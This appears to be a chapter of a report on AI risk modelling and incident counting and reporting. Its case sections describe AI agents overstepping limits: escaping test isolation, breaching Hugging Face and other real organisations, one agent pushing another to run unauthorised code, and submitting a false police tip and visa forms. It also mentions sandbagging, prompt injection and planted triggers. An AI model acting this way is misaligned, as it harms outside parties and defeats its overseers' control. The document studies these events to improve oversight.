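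Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect of AI for this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate specialists. Seven of the nine risk models showed higher risk with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. All nine assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities, and none includes improvements that defenders might make in response. Both assumptions push the estimate up. A developer whose safeguards stop half of attackers from getting useful help would have to add that as another factor before using the result in a release decision.

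### Coarse bands instead of precise values

Wisakanto and colleagues also use scenarios to trace how an aspect of an AI system could lead to harm in society, but they are more doubtful about precise figures. An AI system can fail in ways its designers never listed, and its behaviour can change with each round of training. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

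For rare or new events with little history, they therefore want assessors to choose a likelihood band about an order of magnitude wide and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. In Murray and colleagues' summary of the procedure, the assessor multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. The assessor then combines the resulting likelihood band with a severity band, on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels. A report card lists the levels for all the risks assessed.

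With tenfold bands, an assessor wouldn't have to decide which average was right in the ransomware baseline, because the totals of $26 million and $35 million both fall between $10 million and $100 million. But bands this wide are a problem near a threshold. In the earlier example of a developer with a limit of $4 million a year in added losses, estimates of $3.5 million and $5 million would fall in the same band, although only the first is acceptable.

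Bands also work badly for long chains of small steps. The ransomware model has nine stages, each with a most likely probability between 50% and 90%, so all nine would fall in the band from 10% to 100%. Multiplying nine such bands gives a range from one in a billion to certainty. Bands make more sense for a whole scenario, or for two or three large steps, especially for harms with few past cases, such as a biological attack. There have been enough ransomware attacks to support finer estimates.

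### Why scenarios and estimates have to be built together

Both methods assume that building scenarios and quantifying them are parts of one job. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues for this. Decision-makers need estimates to weigh one risk against another, or against a benefit. They also need scenarios, because otherwise nobody knows what the estimates leave out.

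They found that most existing work on AI treats the two separately. Developers measure capabilities and report the scores, which are only inputs to a risk model. When there is no scenario, people also tend to measure what is easy instead of the step that matters most. And without the links between steps, an estimator can't account for one step affecting another.

This is hard to avoid, even in SaferAI's own cyber models. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money), so they also used their two benchmarks of technical hacking for those steps, assuming that skill at one gives some indication of skill at the other. Hacking scores are a weak basis for estimating how well a model writes a false invoice. But because the scenario includes social engineering as a step, readers can at least see that a test for it is missing.

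Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Each sector combines probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimate is, such as the FAA's ban on designs in which a single failure is catastrophic. The researchers credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in such industries. That claim is plausible but hard to establish, because equipment, training and regulation also improved over the same decades.

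### Nuclear power's first full study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, used event trees to lay out accident sequences for two reactors and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

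The most useful finding by Rasmussen's team was that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. An accident of the kind the study had singled out happened in March 1979, when a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

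The estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is harder to defend. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been about 2%. A single accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to doubt it.

A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis had already reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

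The reviewers also criticised how the study dealt with failures that share a cause. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown the problem. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set light to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems meant to back each other up.

### When steps depend on each other

The same error can occur with attackers. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, both succeed in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of attempts. Now suppose half the attempts come from skilled groups that succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half come from unskilled groups that succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but both steps succeed in 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%, of attempts.

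The error from assuming that steps are independent grows with the number of steps. With nine such steps, that assumption gives a success rate of 0.2%, while the mixture of skilled and unskilled groups gives 19%, about a hundred times as high.

Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the two-step example, the correct answer for the second step is 82%, because most of the groups that get that far are skilled. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 gives the correct total of 0.41. The method works if specialists picture the groups that remain at each step. A specialist who pictures an average group every time will answer 50% for the second step, which reintroduces the error.

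Other links are missing from the model. A higher success rate should attract more groups, but Murray and colleagues don't connect the two. If AI doubled the success rate and the better odds then doubled the number of groups, losses would rise fourfold instead of twofold.

If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), the benchmark scores and risk estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once a risk model includes it. Adding more scenarios would not correct the error, because their estimates would be too low as well.

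### Numbers that look firmer than they are

The ransomware model assigns a number to every quantity, but some of those numbers depend on choices that could easily have been different. The model uses 40% as the share of groups that both lock and steal files because one source had that figure in the most directly usable form. In another source that Murray and colleagues cite, 83% of ransomware cases involved stolen data, though some of those cases may not have involved locked files. Using 83% would give 19 groups instead of about nine and double the expected loss.

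The parameters are also less separate than they appear in the table. Murray and colleagues got the figure of 350 attempts by assuming that a group of ten has about 35 successful attacks a year and that about 10% of attempts succeed. But their stage probabilities multiply to a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, 35 successes would take almost 550 attempts, which is above the table's high value for attempts.

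Simulation can't correct such inconsistencies, and it can add misleading results of its own. In two scenarios, attacks on large firms and state espionage, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. This was partly because the simulated specialists expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, if the best guess for the number of groups rises from 10 at baseline to 11 with AI, but the range narrows from 1–40 to 8–14, the average falls from 13.5 to 11 by the approximation used earlier.

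For the scenario that both human and simulated specialists estimated, the increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and see them as more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack deserves more defence. That is reasonable as long as the comparison doesn't depend on differences of a few percent. Publishing the parameters also lets readers find the 40%, replace it and recalculate, which they can't do with a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk.

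### Scenarios that nobody thought of

Wide uncertainty ranges don't account for scenarios missing from the model. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues include no term for unlisted ways an attack could succeed, and their selection rules favour kinds of attack that have happened before. All nine cyber models have human attackers, although specialists had suggested newer combinations of attacker, target and method, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program to attack autonomous vehicles.

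Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified over 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That may be true of the number of attacks but not of the losses. A new kind of attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $50 billion in damage would add $50 million a year to the expected loss, nearly twice the $26 million in the ransomware baseline.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, offer a reply to this problem. They argue that the central limitation of current risk analysis is an incomplete list of catastrophes to which anyone could assign probabilities. Part of the reason is what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Their process has three stages:

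1. Speculation. One group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what would cause each one and what might limit the damage.
2. Underwriting. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost.
3. Synthesis. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures to inform their judgement, and the process can then start again.

They formalise this with a model in which catastrophic losses arrive as sudden jumps at random times. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each occurs multiplied by its average damage. A scenario that nobody has written down therefore counts as zero. They conclude from their own analysis that it helps to keep the writers and underwriters independent, to study several categories of risk in parallel, and to write accounts with plenty of causal detail.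 Independence should make writers less likely to drop an idea because it sounds improbable, and underwriters less likely to defend an idea because it was theirs.

The process answers part of the objection. It assigns people to look beyond past events, which SaferAI's selection rules discourage, and it requires a number for whatever they find. But it still misses any catastrophe that no writer imagines, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach can't eliminate this kind of uncertainty. The underwriters have no history of claims for AI catastrophes, so their figures are also expert judgement. Rich detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes an account less probable but often makes it feel more convincing.

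Two teams writing scenarios separately could help estimate how many scenarios are missing. Suppose one team writes 20 and the other writes 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its own 15 may be about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because people who have read the same papers tend to think of the same scenarios.

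## Defining near misses and small harms so that they can be counted

A risk model contains many rates that nobody has measured, and the natural way to estimate them is to count real events. But a count can't be interpreted until someone has specified what qualifies as an event, how severe it has to be, and how much activity the count covers.

Figures on Anthropic's Claude models show how much an incident rate depends on which records are counted. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems, or one per 47,000 records. After a later scan of 481 million transcripts, the total was four, or one per 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million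 transcripts to find four models*. Most of the added transcripts probably came from work in which such a break-in could hardly have happened, so the lower rate does not mean the models had become 2,500 times safer.

All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner built. The useful rate is therefore the number of incidents per run of those tests, and neither total is enough to calculate it. If there were, hypothetically, 2,000 such runs, the rate would be one in 500.

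The count also depends on how severe an event has to be to be included. When Anthropic widened its review, it first looked for more events as severe as the break-ins and found none, according to a company statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). It then looked for milder cases and found several.

### Three sets of definitions

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or harm of similar gravity. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so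 the term covers both near misses and flaws that have not yet caused any event.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate the two. They describe four stages, which the ransomware example can illustrate:

- Hazard: a condition of the system, such as a model's ability to write malware.
- Situation: a hazard exposed to the outside world, such as the same model on public release with a filter that a false story can defeat.
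- Near miss: an event that could have caused harm but did not. The malware reaches a dental practice and security software stops it.
- Harm event: the practice loses its files.

Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents. They do not claim their definition is ready for practical use, and they found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025.

The newest definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, meaning AI systems that can act on their own. Three US agencies published it, namely the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure from cyberattacks. The guidance uses the current administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

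In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the means by which people oversee it. The event counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

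| | Flaw with no event yet | Event without harm | Event with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Incident or serious incident |
| Wei and Heim | Hazard or situation | Near miss | Harm event |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | No term | Control incident if an agent broke a limit, control near-miss if it nearly did | The same test applies |

Suppose a developer's log contains 50 events. Five caused harm, the other 45 could have, and in 30 of the 50 an agent broke one of the operator's limits. The developer had 5 incidents under the OECD's definition, 50 under Wei and Heim's and 30 under the agencies'. Two companies' totals can therefore be compared only if both used the same definition.

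The simplest remedy is to ask separately, for every event, whether the agent broke a limit and whether anyone was harmed. For someone estimating the risk of harm, a control incident that harmed nobody is a near miss if it could have led to harm.

### Why the US definition excludes attackers

The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat its actions as instructed. They do the same when someone has secretly built a trigger for bad behaviour into the model.

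The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of event call for different repairs, and a single total for both would help with neither. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, can produce the same headline as an agent that breaks its rules without being prompted. After a jailbreak, the developer needs better filters and checks on users. If nobody prompted the agent, the developer has to examine how the model was trained and how well it is contained.

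But the exclusion leaves out much of what a frontier risk estimate has to cover. Five months earlier, a NIST workshop presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had proposed a broader scheme with two categories, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from their misuse or malfunction, including help with a biological weapon. The ransomware case belongs in the second category. It is not a control incident, because the model did what the criminal asked. A list of control incidents would therefore omit such cases, however many gangs were using the model.

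Malfunctions that break no limit are also missing. Raunak and Cihon's examples include a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, which can do serious harm without any agent leaving its assigned task. A log meant for risk estimation should therefore record all of these events and note whether an attacker, an ordinary user or the agent itself started each one. Analysts can then select the control incidents when they need only those.

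### Four cases disclosed in 2026

**The breach of Hugging Face.** In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both limits and searched outside services for answers to their test tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

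Several safeguards failed before that. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity made the service unavailable. Staff repaired it and tests resumed on July 7, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on July 19.

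OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. This is both a control incident and a small-scale harm, because the feared event of the same kind is an attack that disables essential services.

One exchange between agents is hard to code. An agent questioned whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A coder who regards the second agent as an adversarial source would have to classify the first agent's next actions as "instructed" and exclude them. It is better to treat the group as one actor, which the definition allows because it refers to "one or more" agents.

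**Break-ins by Claude models.** *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents that also came from tests of hacking ability. The models were instructed to attack simulated targets and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They crossed from the simulation into the systems of real organisations.

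No technical barrier stopped the models. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that one unreleased model broke off when it realised that the target was real. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, a model went to great lengths to publish a malicious package in a public software repository. The company found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

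These actions are control incidents, although one could argue that the operator instructed them by ordering an attack. The order covered only simulated targets, and the agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. The harm included unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, which the victims would have had to check and repair.

Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. A department spokesman said that officials processed none of them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026.

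Anthropic, without naming an agency, described a test in which a model was meant to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real one. Hoefer treats the two accounts as the same episode, and they probably are. Nothing in the test prevented the model from crossing the boundary between the practice form and the real one. The department reported no compromise of its systems, so the actual harm was at most some staff time.

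On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the page's form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description in the area. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledges in its report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms.

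A spam filter caught the AI model's false homicide tip before it reached investigators. Police found no unauthorised access to their systems and no compromised data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*. Anthropic noticed the submission only in late September.

| Case | OECD | Wei and Heim | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Incident | Harm event | Control incident |
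| Claude break-ins | Incident | Harm event | Control incident |
| Visa forms | Hazard | Near miss | Control incident |
| False tip | Hazard | Near miss | Control incident if an implicit limit counts |

The codes for the break-ins assume that unauthorised access is a harm in itself. The code for the false tip depends on whether "don't lie to the police" was an implicit limit on the task. It surely was, since no operator would have approved the tip. But two coders could reasonably disagree about what other limits an operator implies, so each should write down the limits they assume.

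Counting only breaches of explicit limits would be easier, but people can predict and exploit the gaps in literal rules. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminal had also taken the encryption key.

### When a blocked attempt counts

On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run tried to reach the internet because its task required files it could not otherwise get. It failed, but other agents succeeded eighteen days later. The failed attempt looks like a near miss in hindsight, but a coder classifying it that day might not have called the risk "reasonably foreseeable".

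Counting every blocked attempt as a near miss creates a different problem, because the count can rise when a filter improves. Suppose criminals send a model 1,000 requests for malware a month and the filter blocks 900. If the developer improves the filter so that it blocks 950, the number of requests that get through halves, from 100 to 50, but the number of near misses rises from 900 to 950.

A workable rule is to count a blocked attempt as a near miss only if the safeguard that stopped it was the last one before the boundary or harm in question, and to count other blocked attempts separately. Under this rule, a malware request that the filter refuses is an attempt, because the malware would still have had to get past the firm's security software. Malware that the security software stops is a near miss. The agent's failed attempt in May was a near miss for internet access if no other control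 would have stopped it.

Analysts will sometimes want to change the rule later and recount, which they can do only if the developer has kept records of the blocked attempts. According to the National Law Review, the guidance asks organisations to preserve rejected actions as far as an investigation needs them.

Borrowed ratios are risky for the same reason. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, or between four and five harmless reports for each harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Both could be right, because the study counted only reported incidents while the estimate covered all occurrences. But an AI developer that used the wrong ratio to fill a gap in its data could be off by a factor of more than sixty.

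### One event or twenty

The visa forms could count as 20 events, one for each form, or as two, one for each month in which a model submitted any. The Hugging Face breach could count as one event, one for each of the 41 servers, or one for each agent that took part. Anthropic counted its break-ins by victim, which gave four incidents. One of these covers four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website, so counting by run would give at least seven.

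Incidents must be counted in the same unit as exposure. If a developer measures exposure in runs, it should count the runs in which an incident occurred. When an agent submits 20 forms in one of 1,000 runs, the rate is one run in 1,000. Reporting 20 incidents in 1,000 runs would overstate the rate twentyfold.

Now suppose that 20 runs each submit one form because the same practice page failed to load. The rate for that test is still 20 in 1,000, but the developer has found only one fault, and repairing the page may prevent all 20 submissions. Each run therefore needs its own entry, plus a label shared by all runs with the same cause.

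The label also helps with events that stretch over time. OpenAI's agents first left messages for each other in May and reached Hugging Face's servers in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A log with only one entry, for July, would omit these earlier events, so it couldn't be used to estimate how often such signs precede a breach. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research would not cover them either, because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

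### Tests with the safeguards off

Developers often switch safeguards off for a test to find out what the model could do without them. OpenAI's models ran without the cybersecurity filters it uses in its products. Anthropic also deliberately ran its models without their usual cyber safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Events from these tests and events from deployment need separate rates. Suppose a developer records 5 events in 100,000 test runs with safeguards off, and 1 event in 10 million sessions with customers. The test rate is one in 20,000 and the deployment rate is one in 10 million. Pooling the data gives a rate of about one in 1.7 million, which is wrong for both settings.

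Discarding the tests would be just as wrong. Hugging Face was a real company with real data, so the harm belongs in any estimate of the risk that testing itself creates. The events also show what a model may do if its safeguards fail in deployment, but estimating deployment risk from them requires a separate figure for how often the safeguards fail.

"Test" is also too broad a category for this purpose. The models in Anthropic's July incidents had internet access by mistake. In an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. The tests in both cases ran without cyber safeguards. An allowlist of permitted websites might have prevented either kind of incident, but a check for accidental connections would have prevented only the first. The log should therefore record whether each safeguard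 was on, off or broken.

### Telling a safeguard's success from luck

The spam filter in Philadelphia stopped the false tip, but police did not explain why it did so. The model had left the form's name and contact fields blank. The filter would probably stop the same model again if it rejects all tips without contact details, but the next false tip might get through if the filter reacted to some quirk of wording. It was designed to remove junk, not to recognise a plausible lie from an AI system.

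To judge whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, the coder can imagine the same event happening ten more times with small variations. If the safeguard would stop nearly all ten, the coder can credit it. If it would stop only some, the coder should record partial luck and give the reason. In the visa form case, officials reliably reject incomplete applications, but it was partly luck that the model left all 20 incomplete.

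The unreleased Claude model that broke off its attack had a reason for stopping, and no outside barrier stopped it, so the case shouldn't be coded as luck or as a barrier. Anthropic found this encouraging but wanted more testing. Coders should record "the agent stopped itself" separately, because an estimator needs to know how often a model does this before relying on it to do so.

Ten near misses that a dependable safeguard stopped are much less worrying than ten that ended by chance, because they imply a lower escalation probability. If the log records both kinds only as "no harm", nobody can separate them afterwards.

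### How severe it was and how severe it could have been

Each event needs one figure for the harm that occurred and another for the worst harm that could credibly have followed. The agencies ask organisations to set up severity scoring but list it as an area for future work, so no common scale exists yet. Until one does, coders can record the cost in tenfold bands, along with the number of people affected. For example, a dental practice's loss of $6,000 of work falls in the $1,000 to $10,000 band.

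The lowest band needs a floor because, as Wei and Heim warn, a threshold set too low can swamp a reporting system with reports of doubtful value. One option is to log every event automatically and ask people to investigate only those above the floor, plus any below it that could credibly have caused much worse harm.

Coders can easily exaggerate which outcomes are "credible". With enough imagination, a false police tip could end in a riot. To limit this, the coder can change one condition at a time and name it. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives might have spent days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. That would be bad but not catastrophic, and no single change would make it a catastrophe. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital network instead of Hugging Face, they might have interrupted patients' care. The two events should be recorded very differently,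 even though in both cases agents did something nobody had asked for.

The kind of harm the event could have led to also matters. The false tip is evidence about agents that act on real websites without permission, but it is hardly evidence about ransomware, so it shouldn't be counted as a near miss in a ransomware model.

### Choosing the exposure

For malware that gets past a filter, the right exposure is the number of malware requests, not of all conversations. For the visa forms, it is the number of test runs in which a model could reach the live form, and ideally the number in which the practice version failed.

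Runs are the easiest unit to count, but they differ in length. Suppose a developer does 9,000 runs of ten minutes and 1,000 runs of a full day, and has five control incidents, all in the long runs. That is one incident per 2,000 runs. Next month it plans 5,000 runs, each a full day. The rate per run predicts 2.5 incidents. But the first month's runs added up to about 1,060 agent-days, and the rate per agent-day predicts about 24 incidents. Agent-days are the better unit whenever longer runs give an agent more opportunity to go wrong.

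Time alone isn't an adequate measure of exposure if some tasks are much more dangerous than others. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. A developer that removed the unsolved tasks could sharply lower its incident rate without making its models any safer. Developers should report exposure separately for tasks that models can solve and tasks they can't.

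The analyst also has to leave unchecked activity out of the denominator. If a monitor covers half the agent-days, only that half counts, since an event in the other half would have gone unnoticed. The same applies to a model's reasoning or actions that the developer deleted before the review.

### A minimum event record

Eight fields are enough to apply all of these rules. The example is the false tip.

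| Field | What to enter | False tip |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version and the tools it could use | Claude Haiku 4.5 with access to live web pages |
| Task | What the operator asked for, and whether it was a test or deployment | Test: make up example tasks on random pages and perform them |
| Boundary | The limit that the agent broke or nearly broke, whether it was explicit, and who or what started the event | Implicit limit on sending false information to the police; the agent started it |
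| Safeguards present | Each one that was on, off or broken | Written instructions, which did not mention forms; the police website's spam filter |
| What stopped it | A safeguard, a person, the agent itself, chance or nothing | Spam filter, for unknown reasons; possibly partial luck |
| Actual harm | Type and cost band | None to the investigation |
| Credible worst harm | Type, cost band and the one condition that would have to change | Days of wasted police work or suspicion of an innocent person, if the filter had missed it |
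| Exposure | Amount of checked activity in which the event could have happened | Number of live forms the test encountered, from Anthropic's logs |

Developers should create the exposure entry from their logs on a regular schedule, including for periods with no events. If they calculate exposure only after something goes wrong, months without events are left out of the denominator and the rate comes out too high. A coder who doesn't know what belongs in a field should write "unknown", because a later reader could take a blank under "safeguards present" to mean there were none.

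## Getting the events reported

An event record is useful to an estimator only if someone fills it in and sends it to people who can compare it with others. In 2026 AI developers mostly decided for themselves whether and when to report events. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

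### Seven choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices. They compared American systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table uses the seven choices to compare two systems that differ on most of them: the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices.

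| Choice | Options | ASRS | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others, to a company, a regulator or another body | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, to NASA | Mostly manufacturers, to the FDA |
| Type of event | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
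| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Harm, and malfunctions that could cause it |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing of lessons | Disclosure and regulatory action |

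A reporting system's purpose largely determines the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet, but if the regulator promises never to act on a report, it can't use that report to hold a careless company to account. The usual solution is to run two systems side by side, one for each purpose.

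Asking several groups to report also yields more complete data. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

Members of the public are unlikely to fill the gap by reporting AI harms to a government agency. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Someone harmed by a chatbot will probably complain to the company that runs the app, which may use another company's model. In that case, the model's developer hears of the harm only if the app company passes the complaint on.

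But extra channels can make the data harder to combine. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard avoids this for pollution and rail accidents by running a single National Response Center, which takes each report and forwards it to the right agency.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

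The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over running it the next year. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes his own report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out, and he flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but another pilot could easily make the same mistake in worse conditions.

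A report goes through five steps:

1. The pilot describes the event to NASA and gives a name and contact details.
2. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
3. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, and may call the pilot to ask what happened. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
4. The analysts remove names and other details that could identify the pilot.
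5. NASA puts the report in a public database and publishes lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.

The FAA can't use the pilot's report as evidence in an enforcement case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. To avoid these penalties, the pilot must have filed within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

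ASRS had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, or over 40,000 a year on average. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the protections, the choice of NASA, and the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry in the design. They found that the model has not succeeded elsewhere. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

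AI may be closer to rail than to aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. AI also has no obvious equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in which companies would report security incidents to each other. Accascina welcomes the idea but objects that governments would be only "non-controlling observers" and that no public institution would receive the reports.

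### What compulsion adds

Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days if one of their products may have caused a death or serious injury, or within five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A law can therefore require companies to report near misses, as long as it ties those near misses to a specific harm.

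According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database under these requirements. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. Another study found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general.

Companies can still exploit vague wording. When US road safety officials asked car manufacturers for documents about defects, some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problems the officials had identified.

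*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that the US should start with a reporting system for harmful events because it would ease several obstacles to regulating AI. Regulators can't foresee many of the risks, and they know much less than the companies do. Without evidence of what has gone wrong, political debate falls back on ideology. Regulators also have little money for licensing or audits. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

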